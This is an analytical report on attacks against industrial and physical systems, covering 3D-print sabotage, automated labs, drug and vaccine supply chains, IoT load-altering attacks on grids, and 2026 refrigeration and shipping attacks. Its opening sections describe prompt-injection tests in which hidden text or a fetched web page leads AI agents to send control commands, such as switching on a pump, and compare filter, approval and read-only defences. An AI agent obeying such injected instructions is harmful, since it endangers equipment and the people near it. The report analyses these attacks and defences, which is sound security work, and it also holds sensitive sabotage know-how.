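Some AI tools write the programs that industrial controllers run. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* reports that in December 2026 the two companies demonstrated an agent that runs on a plant's own hardware and generates code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), with a product due in early 2027. Running the agent locally keeps the plant's data private, but it would not stop the agent from following an instruction hidden in a file that an engineer gives it. The review *Downsides of Smartness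 Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) reports that prompt injection introduced unsafe commands in some tests of model-written PLC code.

Researchers have gone further and let agents operate machines. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), each factory module has a tool server through which agents can run it directly. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an agent that turns plans into function calls on field equipment. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites another project, in which a language model changes settings on a spray-coating machine. That project has no safety check between the model and the controller, although the project's designers note that one could be added.

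The most direct tests of prompt injection in a control system come from the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet. For *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025), the researcher downloaded an open-source connector that gives an AI assistant read and write access to Siemens supervisory control software, then built a mock-up of that software. Hidden instructions made the assistant take actions on the mock-up that the user did not intend. In a follow-up four months later (veganmosfet, 2025), an agent was told to fetch a web page and switched on a pump in the test system. The researcher tried several models and reported that "all models failed".

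The tests show that a web page can cause an AI agent to send a control command, using software that anyone can download. But the first test moved no real equipment, and the attack might have been less effective in a real plant. A controller can accept a new value without any lasting effect on the process, which is why the agents in *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI attacks on PLCs, have to check how the process responds after each change. A real plant may also have interlocks that a mock-up lacks.

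An AI tool can gain access to a plant's equipment without anyone at the plant deciding to allow it. AI tools on an engineer's laptop can work with the permissions of whoever is logged in, according to Manufacturing Business Technology. Engineers often log in to control dashboards and remote access portals, so a tool installed to summarise email might be able to reach a pump.

### Filters, approvals and read-only access

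Defences can try to keep the model from obeying an injected instruction, or limit what happens if it does. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three of the first kind: adding a warning to ignore text in the scene, having a second call to the same model check the plan, and masking all text in the image before the model saw it.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
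| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text masked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The remaining failures were uneven. When the operator had spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes every time, even with the warning. As with the stop sign stickers, a low average success rate can include an attack that always works.

Masking stopped every attack, but a robot that has to read medicine labels or shelf numbers cannot use it. Masking also hides signs that a robot should obey. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected GPT-4o agent with a real robot arm ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and moved a toy it should have left alone. It also refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. The researchers' system, which judges whether a text is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly,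 but two cases are too few to show that it is reliable.

A filter that reads only the command has a further problem, because the same words can be safe or dangerous depending on the state of the machine. Taukoor and colleagues give an example that suits the tank: opening the inlet valve is fine at 50 per cent full and unsafe at 96 per cent. They wrote 15 such pairs and asked four small open models to allow or deny each command. If a model sees only the text and denies the command with probability q, the number of correct answers it can expect per pair is

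$$q + (1-q) = 1$$

whatever q is, so better training cannot help. When the researchers supplied the rules and the state of the machine, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15, although the same rules had defined the right answers, so this shows only that the information was sufficient. They ran nothing on real or simulated equipment. In a plant, such a program would also need truthful readings.

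Human confirmation requires a person to approve the model's action before the equipment carries it out. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) goes as far as saying that the model should never have authority to execute anything. Confirmation works best against an action that nobody asked for, such as opening a window after a question about meetings. It is weaker when the attacker has only altered a number in a change the engineer requested, especially if the engineer approves dozens of changes a day. The confirmation request should at least show the old and new values. The software that sends the command should generate this request, because a misled model could describe the change wrongly.

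Read-only access does not depend on the model or the engineer noticing anything. For an attack through the agent's own tools,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{model obeys}) \times P(\text{command takes effect} \mid \text{model obeys})$$

A better filter lowers the first factor by an amount that varies with the model and the wording, while removing write access makes the second factor zero. If veganmosfet's connector had been read-only, the hidden text could not have changed anything in the control system, even if the assistant had fully obeyed it. This argument rests more on the design of the systems than on a direct comparison, but the filter results support it, since the only filter that stopped every note also made the robot unable to read.

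The restriction has to be in the connector or the account, because an instruction not to write to the equipment is only more text in the model's input, which it may not follow. Even with the restriction, a misled agent can still give an engineer bad advice, leak data, or write PLC code that affects the equipment once somebody loads it.

A robot arm or a drone cannot do its job with read-only access. The nearest equivalent for these machines is a limit that the model cannot change, such as a distance sensor that applies the brakes on its own. Such a sensor would have stopped the small vehicle in *CHAI* before it reached the obstacle, regardless of the text on the sign.

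## Sabotage of manufactured goods and automated laboratories

A saboteur can do harm through a machine that is working correctly. A 3D printer may accurately follow a file that describes a faulty part, and the part may fail months later while someone else is using it. Staff can see a tank overflowing, but here the production line is working normally, so they have no visible sign of a problem.

Researchers have studied this kind of sabotage mostly on 3D printers, which build a part in thin layers from a computer file. A printer forms the material as well as the shape, so its temperature, speed and layer thickness also affect the part's strength. A milling machine cuts the part from an existing block, so the part's strength depends mainly on the metal supplied.

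### From design file to finished part

A designer draws the part on a computer and exports it as a mesh of small triangles that approximates its surface. A program called a slicer cuts this model into layers and converts them into machine instructions for the nozzle's movement, the amount of material to feed and the temperature. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, carries out these instructions. A manufacturer of metal parts may then heat-treat and machine the part, scan it with ultrasound and approve it for delivery.

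| Stage | What a change could do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Design file | Put a hidden cavity in every copy | Comparison with a trusted copy of the file |
| Machine instructions | Leave gaps in the material or shrink the part | Weighing, measuring, checking against the design |
| Process settings | Weaken the bonds between layers | Separate sensors, or breaking a test piece |
| Inspection | Pass a bad part or reject a good one | A second instrument |
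| Release | Attach good results to a bad batch | Retesting, or records on a separate system |

*dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes fixed changes from ones an attacker can switch on and off. A cavity in the design file appears in every copy of the part, which spreads the damage but gives inspectors more chances to find it. Malicious firmware could spoil only some parts or layers and leave the design file unchanged. An attacker may not need to alter a file, since slight delays between layers can also change a part's strength.

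Checking one stage therefore gives little assurance about the next. In an example from Washington State University's *Cybersecurity in Advanced Manufacturing* (2026), the attacker skips the slicer and sends false instructions straight to the printer, so an engineer who examined the design would find nothing wrong. A digital signature can show that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but *Needle in a Haystack* (2021) points out that tampering can happen before the file is signed or after the signature is checked.

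### A propeller that broke in flight

*dr0wned*, a paper presented at a security workshop in 2017, followed a sabotage attack from an email to a drone crash. The victim in the scenario prints replacement propellers at home for a camera drone. The researchers sent an email that tempted the victim to open a disguised program, which gave them control of the victim's computer. They copied the propeller's design file, developed a weakened version and replaced the original with it. The software flaw they used already had a patch, but the scenario assumes an owner who rarely installs updates.

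Finding a suitable defect took trial and error. The researchers first drilled holes in a finished propeller where the blades meet the hub, but it still ran at full speed without breaking. They then put small gaps inside the joint in the design file. The smallest gaps made no useful difference, while large ones broke the propeller within seconds. The researchers then found a version that looked normal from the outside and failed only after some use.

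On a test bench, a normal propeller ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes, while a sabotaged one broke at 10,457 after about ten seconds. In the flight test, the drone carried one sabotaged propeller and three normal ones. It flew for 1 minute 43 seconds and completed three rapid climbs before the sabotaged propeller broke during the fourth. The fall destroyed a motor and the camera.

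The experiment shows that someone with no physical access to a printer can cause a crash by changing a file. Neither the attack nor the target involved AI. The attack also depended on the owner checking the new propeller only by eye. Running it at full speed on a bench for a few minutes would probably have revealed the problem.

Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that similar attacks are possible on industrial printers that make metal parts for safety-critical systems, but they did not test such an attack. An attacker would have to get the defect past an ultrasound scan and any strength tests, and would need a comparable machine to practise on. Industrial metal printers cost far more than the researchers' printer, which cost about $1,250. But a successful attack on a factory could affect every customer who received the part.

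### Defects within the printer's tolerance

Simple measurements catch the cruder attacks. *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (Hasan, Sternhagen and Roy, 2026) tests altered instructions on two popular desktop 3D printers, assuming the attacker already fully controls the computer that runs the printer. On one printer, a normal part weighed 6.03 grams, but feeding too little plastic reduced this to 4.32 grams and feeding too much raised it to 9.00. A cheap scale would detect either change. Shrinking a part to 98 per cent of its size was invisible to the eye, but callipers would easily show the difference, which is one millimetre on a part 50 millimetres long.

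The researchers also trained an anomaly detector on the printer's logs. It flagged 96 per cent of the log segments from sabotaged prints and 5 per cent of those from normal ones. The second figure follows from the threshold, which they set just above 95 per cent of the normal segments. Each segment covers only a short part of a print, so a long, normal print could set off several false alarms. A more serious weakness is that the logs come from the computer that the attacker controls. The attacker in the study did not alter them, but a real one might. Weighing the printed part on a bench scale avoids this weakness because the scale is not connected to that computer.

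*Sabotaging Material Extrusion-Based 3D Printed Parts through Low-Magnitude Kinetic Manipulation Attacks* (Rais, Ahsan and Ahmed, 2025) describes attacks that weighing and measuring the parts would not reveal. A typical desktop printer may misplace material by 0.05 to 0.2 millimetres even without an attack. The researchers intercepted files on the way to a printer and shifted the nozzle's path by no more than this, and only in the hidden interior of the part. The sabotaged test bars differed from normal ones by less than 0.1 millimetres in width and thickness. The bars they weighed were about 2.9 grams each and differed by less than 0.03 grams.

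The researchers then pulled and bent the bars until they broke. They also tried the attacks against a monitor that uses its own sensors to track the printer's movements and temperature. One of the researchers had helped design the monitor.

| Change inside the part | Largest loss of tensile strength | Largest loss of bending strength | Attacks the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two neighbouring lines | 35% | 29% | All up to 0.1 mm, 18% at 0.2 mm |
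| Gap at one end of the lines | 12% | 26% | All |
| Interior pulled back from the walls | 6% | 6% | All |
| Uneven heights of two layers | 23% | 17% | 40% at 0.05 mm, none at 0.1 mm or more |

The paper's abstract reports a maximum strength loss of 25 per cent, but the measurements show larger losses. The most damaging change had its full effect at 0.1 millimetres, and the monitor never detected it at that size. The monitor was much better at detecting uneven layers. The only size it sometimes missed reduced tensile strength by just 4 per cent.

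A stricter threshold would catch more of these changes, but it would also flag the printer's ordinary errors. The running total that limited attackers at the SWaT tank may be less effective here, because one small, well-placed gap is enough to sabotage the part, and the printer's later movements can be normal.

The bars were simple, and the researchers knew where each one would carry its load. Someone sabotaging a bracket or a gear would need to know how the customer uses it. The strength of unaltered bars also varied widely, with average breaking loads from 937 to 1,345 newtons across the four sets of tensile tests, apparently because the spools of plastic and print settings differed. An engineer who allowed for that much variation might already have allowed for most of the strength lost to sabotage.

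### Testing what the attacker did not touch

Factories that print important parts do more than weigh them. *AM Security Field Overview* (Yampolskiy, 2024) describes a production process that includes non-destructive tests and witness samples, which are small pieces that the manufacturer makes alongside the product and can examine or break. An attacker who lowers the temperature for the whole job also weakens the witness sample, so testing it can expose the sabotage, but the sample will be sound if the attacker changes only the instructions for the product.

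Breaking one of the finished products gives better evidence. A company that makes thousands of identical clips can spare one, but a company that makes a single replacement part for an aircraft would have to rely on a scan that can find the defect. Poor bonding between two lines of material is probably harder to see on a scan than a hole.

*Operational resilience of additively manufactured parts to stealthy cyberphysical attacks* (Cleeman, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) presents programs designed to repair a part while the machine is making it. One corrects faulty geometry without access to the original design. Another measures small defects as they form and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the process. Both worked on a real printing testbed. This would save parts that a factory would otherwise throw away, but the programs rely on sensor readings, and a false reading could presumably cause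 them to alter a sound part. 3Dnatives (2026) reports that the team plans to work on attacks against sensor signals next.

### Laboratories that choose their next experiment

A print job follows instructions fixed in advance, but in some automated laboratories a learned optimiser uses the results of one experiment to choose the next.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes an experiment with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which a language model directed tests of more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells, on 580 plates of tiny wells. The best mixture cost 40 per cent less per gram of protein than the previous record. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, attributes about 29,500 of the mixtures and 480 of the plates to the six main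 rounds of the experiment, which took six months.

GPT-5 wrote each plate's design as a data file, and a program checked the file against rules on permitted ingredients, volumes and layout. Other software turned the approved design into robot instructions. An instrument measured how brightly the wells glowed, which showed how much protein they contained, and the software returned the results to GPT-5.

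The laboratory was less autonomous than the number of experiments suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that the robots ran, prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. Just before the largest jump in performance, they also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and GPT-5 gained access to the web and a paper describing the previous record. The results don't show how much each change contributed. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) also cautions against giving the AI all the credit.

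The checking program matters most for sabotage. It missed fundamental mistakes in two of the 480 plates, which staff discovered only after the robots had run the plates. In one, the model had overridden a required volume, so the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, so none could produce protein.

Two bad plates out of 480 is a good record against accidental errors, but the checker could enforce only the rules that somebody had thought to write. A saboteur could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails. They might introduce it through prompt injection, since the model could read web pages in the later rounds. The checker would still limit the damage, because a misled model could only combine approved ingredients in approved volumes. The attack would probably result in wasted plates and misleading data.

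### False readings and false winners

An attacker could also leave the protocol alone and change the measurements. Suppose an optimiser simply looks for the mixture with the highest reading. If y(x) is the true yield of mixture x and b(x) is the amount that the attacker adds to its reading, the optimiser chooses

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\big[y(x)+b(x)\big]$$

Adding the same amount to every reading does not change the winner. To make a poor mixture P beat a good mixture G, the attacker needs

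$$b(P)-b(G) > y(G)-y(P)$$

If G yields 0.7 grams per litre and P yields 0.4, an attacker who wants P to rank higher must skew the results in its favour by more than 0.3 grams per litre, so they need to know which wells contain which mixture. As with the electricity price forecasts, changing the ranking matters more than the size of the error.

Feeding false results to the optimiser is poisoning if it retrains on each round, and closer to evasion if it is a fixed model that only takes the results as input. In either case, one round of false results can send several later rounds in the wrong direction.

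Smith and colleagues had several safeguards, designed for accuracy rather than security. Each plate contained control reactions, known amounts of purified protein and four copies of every mixture. An attacker who distorted the whole plate would also distort the known samples, while one who changed only selected wells would have to change all four copies consistently. Small changes could still go unnoticed, because copies of the same mixture typically differed by about 17 per cent even after the staff had improved the process.

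The team also repeated promising mixtures by hand in larger tubes, which would catch many errors in the robots' work. But they still measured the tubes' contents by fluorescence in the automated laboratory, so a corrupted instrument could have misled them twice. For one mixture, they used a different method that shows proteins as bands on a gel, which is a better check on the instrument but gives a less exact figure.

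Ginkgo Bioworks now sells an AI-improved reaction mix. If a mix that produced little protein were wrongly selected as the best and sold, customers would soon notice, so it might not stay on the market long. A defect that appears only under unusual conditions could go unnoticed for longer.

A laboratory's computers also process data from physical samples, which may come from strangers. In *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing* (2017), Ney, Koscher and colleagues encoded malicious code in synthetic DNA. They had added a known security flaw to an analysis program, and when that program processed the data from sequencing the DNA, they gained control of the computer. According to the University of Washington's *Computer Security and Privacy in DNA Sequencing*, the team also found signs of similar weaknesses in widely used DNA software, but knew of no real attacks and saw no cause for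 alarm.

An attacker would need to find a usable flaw in the laboratory's own software and make a strand that exploits it, and both are difficult. The strand had no biological function, and the attack exploited ordinary software, not a learned model. The attack matters for data integrity because an intruder who controlled the analysis computer could change the results of other samples too.

Besides risks to product quality, Pauwels warns that someone could misuse an automated laboratory to make harmful biological agents, and that attackers could undermine the software that screens DNA orders.

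### Whether a spoiled batch would reach a patient

Pauwels's scenario of spoiled batches concerns drug factories. An optimiser has less freedom there than in the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment, because regulators approve how a company makes a medicine and usually must approve significant changes too. False sensor readings could still spoil a batch without any change to the approved process.

Suppose the temperature sensor on a fermentation tank reads three degrees too low. The controller heats the tank to compensate, and the drug's active protein breaks down. Before sale, the manufacturer performs release testing, which checks samples for properties such as identity, strength and purity. The batch fails because the protein is too weak. Quality staff, who work separately from production, also review the batch record, which is the history of the ingredients, settings and measurements. They may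 find nothing wrong, because the record contains the same false temperature.

Release testing would therefore protect patients in this case, but the company would still lose the batch. An attacker who wants to cause a shortage does not need to deceive the laboratory. They could also falsify test results so that the company discards good batches, although a retest would expose this.

Getting a harmful batch to patients is much harder. The attacker must also corrupt the tests, cause a defect that the tests do not measure, or spoil so few vials that the samples miss them. If a fraction p of the vials is faulty and the laboratory tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty vial is

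$$P(\text{found}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack on the fermentation tank would affect the whole batch, so if it made the product too weak, testing a single vial would be enough to detect the fault. An attack on the machine that fills the vials might affect only a few of them. If 1 per cent are faulty, testing 20 vials gives only about an 18 per cent chance of finding a faulty one.

This barrier is stronger when the tests are more separate from production. Some factories replace some of the final tests with measurements taken during production, a practice regulators call real-time release testing. This saves time and can give a fuller picture of the batch than a few samples, but the factory might then approve a spoiled batch using readings from the same sensor that helped to spoil it. A shared database creates a similar problem if one intruder can edit both the batch record and the laboratory results.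 A separate temperature probe would reveal the false reading in the example, and an outside laboratory can later retest samples that the company keeps from each batch.

Cell therapies are probably the most vulnerable of the products Pauwels lists. A manufacturer may make a batch from one patient's cells, with little material to spare for testing and little time before the product expires. The patient may be too ill to wait for another batch. Even if testing works perfectly, rejecting the batch could leave the patient without treatment. An antibiotic manufacturer, by contrast, can usually make more or release older stock.

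### Phishing in the vaccine cold chain

Release testing cannot detect damage that happens afterwards. A vaccine can still spoil in a warm warehouse, which is why a phishing campaign that IBM disclosed in December 2020 caused concern. IBM found that the campaign had started that September. The sender posed as an executive at Haier Biomedical, a Chinese supplier of vaccine refrigeration, and requested price quotations connected with an international programme for cold-storage equipment. An attachment prompted recipients to enter their passwords to view it.

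The targets included the European Commission's customs directorate and companies that make solar panels, which power some vaccine refrigerators. Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva, in *The COVID-19 vaccine's global cold chain continues to be a target*, later identified further emails to 44 companies in 14 countries. The sender knew the industry well enough to mention particular refrigerator models.

IBM could not establish who was responsible or whether the campaign had succeeded. It suspected a government, partly because an ordinary criminal would have had no obvious way to make money from the campaign. IBM wrote that the purpose "may have been" to collect passwords that would later give access to networks and to information about vaccine distribution. CISA's *IBM Releases Report on Cyber Actors Targeting the COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2020) stated that purpose without the "may".

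Neither account reports that anyone changed a temperature, redirected a shipment or damaged a vaccine. The additional emails date from 7 to 9 September 2020, months before the vaccines were approved, so there was hardly any stock to spoil. Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva think the attacker was preparing for later access. They also warn that disrupting storage or transport could make vaccines ineffective or unsafe.

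Espionage explains the evidence at least as well as planned sabotage. Stolen passwords could have given the attacker access to delivery schedules, prices and negotiations between governments and suppliers, all valuable in 2020. To warm a shipment, the attacker would have needed to use an executive's email account to reach something that affects storage, such as a refrigeration controller or delivery instructions. Shipments of temperature-sensitive medicines often travel with temperature loggers, so the attacker would also have had to falsify those readings or hope that nobody checked them.

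## Connected consumer and commercial devices used at scale

The vaccine phishing emails went to people who might have had access to refrigeration equipment. In October 2026, attackers directly changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets, in a single night. They could reuse the same plan because many shops used the same kinds of controllers and had left them open to the internet. Homes and car parks also contain many similar devices, such as air conditioners and car chargers. Researchers have studied whether an attacker could disturb a power grid by switching many of them on or off at once.

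### Three ways to weaponise a device

An attacker can take over a civilian device remotely, alter it before delivery, or simply buy one and use it as a weapon.

Remote takeover relies on functions the device already has. A hijacked freezer can warm its contents and a hijacked charger can draw power at a bad moment, but neither can explode like the pagers in Lebanon in 2024, which already contained explosives when they reached their users. Attackers can make up for this limit through scale, since sending the same command to another thousand devices takes almost no extra effort. Some manufacturers already have this kind of control over what they sell. Policy Options describes stolen farm machines and newly repaired trains that stopped working after remote intervention.

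Commercial drones are the main example of a device that people openly repurpose. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have fitted explosives to small drones of the kind sold to hobbyists, and have used unarmed ones to find targets for artillery. The user owns the drone and does not need to hack it, so better passwords and software updates offer no protection. Export controls and radio jamming are more relevant, although jamming does not stop a drone that is controlled through a fibre-optic cable or uses image recognition to follow its target.

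### How appliances could disturb a grid

A grid must always produce as much power as its customers use. If 100,000 electric heaters switch on together, the extra energy comes at first from the rotation of the generators. They slow down, which lowers the frequency of the alternating current. Most research on grid attacks had looked at utilities and large generators, but *IoT-enabled Distributed Cyber-attacks on Transmission and Distribution Grids* (2017) considered load-altering attacks, which target many small internet-connected loads.

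The initial speed of the fall follows from the energy stored in the generators:

$$E = HS\left(\frac{f}{f_0}\right)^2$$

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, f is the actual one and S is the combined rating of the generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply their full rated output. Extra demand ΔP drains this energy at a rate of ΔP, so the frequency initially falls at

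$$\left|\frac{df}{dt}\right| = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has generators rated at 30 GW in total, with an inertia constant (H) of 5 seconds. If an attacker suddenly adds 300 MW of demand by switching on 100,000 devices of 3 kW each, the frequency starts to fall at 0.05 Hz per second. On an island grid one tenth the size with the same H, the same devices would make the frequency fall ten times as fast.

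At 0.05 Hz per second, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in 20 seconds if nothing responded. Reserve generators respond within seconds, and if they add 3,000 MW for every hertz that the frequency falls, it settles only about 0.1 Hz below normal. In continental Europe, equipment starts to disconnect customers automatically at about 49 Hz, so under these assumptions the attacker would need 3,000 MW, or a million devices. They would need fewer if the reserves ran out first or responded too slowly.

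Grid operators prepare for shocks like this because power stations sometimes fail without warning. A large nuclear reactor can supply more than 1,000 MW, so suddenly losing one would disrupt the grid more than the 300 MW attack.

The attacker also has to hijack more devices than it needs to switch on, because a heater that is already on cannot add demand. If only a quarter of the hijacked devices are idle and ready to start, the attacker needs to hijack 400,000 to add 300 MW. A car charger can add demand only when a car is plugged in, and air conditioners may be shut off all winter.

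*Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) cites Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that controlled up to 600,000 devices. That many air conditioners, at the paper's assumed rating of 2 kW each, would draw 1,200 MW. But Mirai mainly infected cameras, routers and video recorders, which use a few watts each. It shows that attackers can hijack hundreds of thousands of poorly secured devices, but not that they can hijack as many high-power ones.

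### Would it cause a blackout?

Soltan, Mittal and Poor brought this attack to wide attention with *BlackIoT* (2018), which simulated botnets of high-wattage appliances. They found that such a botnet could make the grid's frequency unstable and could also cause power lines to fail one after another across a wide area. For example, an attacker might raise demand in one region and lower it by the same amount in another. The frequency would hardly change, but the lines between the regions could become overloaded. When protective equipment disconnects an overloaded line, its power shifts to other lines and may overload those too. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) then presented what it describes as the first practical defences against these line failures.

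Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in 2019 that a grid's existing protections usually prevent a wide blackout. One of these protections, load shedding, automatically disconnects some customers to bring demand back into line with supply, so an attack could leave some neighbourhoods without power even when the protections work. Consistent with this, *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) gives load shedding and generators tripping offline as the severe outcomes demonstrated in earlier work.

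The reply is the better guide to a well-run grid, because a simulation without protections leaves out the equipment designed to stop a cascade. It is less reassuring for a grid that is small, already short of reserves, or has just lost a major line. Wind and solar farms also add little or no rotating mass, though their electronics can be designed to imitate its effect. If H fell from 5 seconds to 2.5, the frequency would fall twice as fast and the protections would have less time to act. Large batteries can partly compensate because they respond faster than most generators.

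All of these results come from models. *Public Plug-in Electric Vehicles + Grid Data* (2019) noted that nobody had carried out such an attack on a power grid.

### Where an algorithm helps

Switching devices at the same moment takes only a timer or a broadcast command. An algorithm becomes useful when the attacker has too few devices to cause disruption through numbers alone and has to decide where to use them.

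In the 2017 study, the attacker calculates how much to change demand at each point in the grid to do the most damage. This requires a good model of the grid, but some of the information is public. The study of electric vehicles based its attack on published data about the grid and charging stations, partly to avoid unrealistic assumptions about what an attacker would know. The 2024 study also accounts for the effort of spreading the malware, so its attacker tries to destabilise the grid while infecting as few devices as possible. Defenders respond by patching devices and changing passwords.

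Timing could also make a small botnet more effective. The vehicle study describes earlier work in which an attacker used live frequency readings to make a grid unstable over several periods. Roughly, the attacker adds demand while the frequency is falling and removes it while the frequency is rising, so each change enlarges the swing. Anyone can measure the frequency at a wall socket, but coordinating the devices is harder because commands sent over the internet arrive at different times. If a swing takes two seconds and the commands arrive a second late, the devices steady the grid instead.

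Operators may find these attacks hard to identify. They do not continuously monitor individual chargers and appliances, and, according to the vehicle study, malicious changes in demand can look like ordinary ones.

None of this requires machine learning, and an attacker with enough devices may not need the calculations either. Many appliances take commands from their manufacturer's cloud service. If one administrator's account can control a whole product line, someone who steals its password can send a command to every device without breaking into any of them. The manufacturer could make this harder by limiting how many devices one account can switch in a minute, or by having each device wait a random time before it starts. Spreading the 300 MW over ten minutes would give generators plenty of time to respond.

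### Refrigeration attacks in 2026

Shops and food producers have already suffered coordinated attacks on their refrigeration. NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) traces the attacks from Israel to American military bases and then to Europe.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| March | A small chain of kosher grocers in Israel | Spoiled frozen food |
| May | A large Israeli food plant | Destroyed compressors, work stopped for over a week |
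| August | Shops on US military bases | Spoiled food |
| 11–12 October | About 700 sites in France | Heavy food losses and at least 15 fires |
| 1–2 November | At least 11 European countries | Spoiled food, and altered settings at three blood-service sites |

According to the French government's account, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), most of the victims belonged to large supermarket groups, but they also included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The attackers struck on a Sunday night, when few staff would have been there to notice, and set the defrost controls to high temperatures. Freezer controllers periodically stop cooling and warm the cooling coils to melt the ice that builds up on them. At one supermarket, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026),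 the attackers reportedly extended this defrost cycle to eight hours and the temperature reached about 50°C.

As with a changed set point on the tank, the controllers followed their settings, and no learned model was involved. DomainTools Investigations points out that such commands look like ordinary maintenance, so a defender has to notice who sent them and when.

Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* reports that store managers put the possible losses in the tens of millions of euros. A loss of €20 million would average less than €30,000 at each of the 700 sites, so the attack would be serious mainly because it hit so many shops. The fires are more worrying than the financial losses because, although they affected only about 2 per cent of the sites, a supermarket fire could kill someone.

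The attack on the Israeli food plant did more damage to equipment. Omri Segev Moyal, whose company Profero responded to the incident, told NPR that the attackers changed safety limits, opened gas pressure valves and turned off alerts. The compressors overworked until they smoked and could not be repaired. The attackers also wiped data from office computers and printed threatening messages on office printers.

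#### How the attackers got in

DomainTools Investigations blames default passwords and settings, and calls the method "trivial". Sekoia, a security company that investigated only one manufacturer's controllers, points to software that owners had not patched. Both may be right, because the attackers hit more than one make of equipment. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026) summarises a joint American warning that mentions both software flaws and weak configurations. France's cybersecurity agency also ruled out a sophisticated attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*.

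An attacker who has worked out how to enter one controller through a default password or an unpatched flaw can enter every similar controller that is open to the internet. The attacker does not need an algorithm to coordinate freezers, because the food in each freezer spoils whatever the others are doing. An attack on a grid does need coordination, because a few thousand heaters that switch on at the wrong time achieve nothing.

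Moyal thinks AI helped the attackers at the Israeli plant. They quickly went from trying simple changes to understanding how the controllers worked, and then tried more configurations than a human could have entered in the time. The number of configurations is weak evidence of AI, since an ordinary script can also send hundreds of settings quickly. How quickly the attackers learned is more suggestive, but they could have practised on a similar controller beforehand.

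#### Who was responsible

France attributes the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Martin (2026) reports in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that the evidence includes Farsi text, and tools and infrastructure that the unit had used to scout other industrial equipment. CERT-FR says the attack also moderately affected equipment at small hydroelectric plants. Moyal also blames Iranian military hackers for the attack on the food plant.

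However, two pro-Russian groups published a video claiming responsibility for the supermarket attacks. DomainTools Investigations found nothing in the video that was not already public. It also notes that nobody outside the French government has verified the government's attribution. That attribution still seems much stronger than the groups' claim, because it rests on technical traces and the work of several agencies, whereas anyone who had read the news could have made the video.

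Responsibility for the November wave is less clear. The French attribution does not cover it, and Romania's national cybersecurity director said he did not suspect a state. CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026) reports that the affected countries are still investigating. The methods matched those used in October, which could mean that the same group returned or that someone copied a simple attack after three weeks of news coverage.

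#### What limited the damage

On the night of the November wave, someone set cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service to 110°C. Staff intervened, and DomainTools Investigations credits independent monitoring with saving the stored products. Matishak (2026) reports in *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks* that it is still unclear whether the supermarket attackers were responsible.

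A separate thermometer with its own alarm therefore seems to have worked against a real attacker, although somebody still had to respond to the alarm. The American agencies also advise owners to review the range of permitted set points. A limit that stopped the controller from heating a freezer to 50°C would have prevented much of the damage in France. But the attackers in Israel changed the safety limits themselves, so a limit stored in the controller gives less protection than a safety interlock such as a thermal cut-out.

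### Ships that share a weak firewall

Up to 50 commercial ships may have had intruders on their networks, according to NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026), which cites American intelligence. An official told NPR that the attackers used known flaws in a brand of firewall that many ships carry, then moved from the ships' office computers to the OT network. The official said the attackers "could have impacted" propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo systems, but gave no example of this happening.

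The best-documented case is the *VL Prosperity*, a supertanker carrying about 2.3 million barrels of oil from Egypt to Texas. *US Coast Guard and FBI board oil tanker to investigate cyber attack* (Cluley, 2026) reports allegations that hackers interfered with the ship's fuel systems and engine speed near Gibraltar in early August and cut its communications for 30 hours. The FBI and the US Coast Guard boarded the ship on 21 August. *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by 'foreign cyber actors'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard said it had signs that "foreign cyber actors" had compromised the network, but no reports of operational disruption. Greig traces the 30-hour figure to an Iranian government-backed news outlet.

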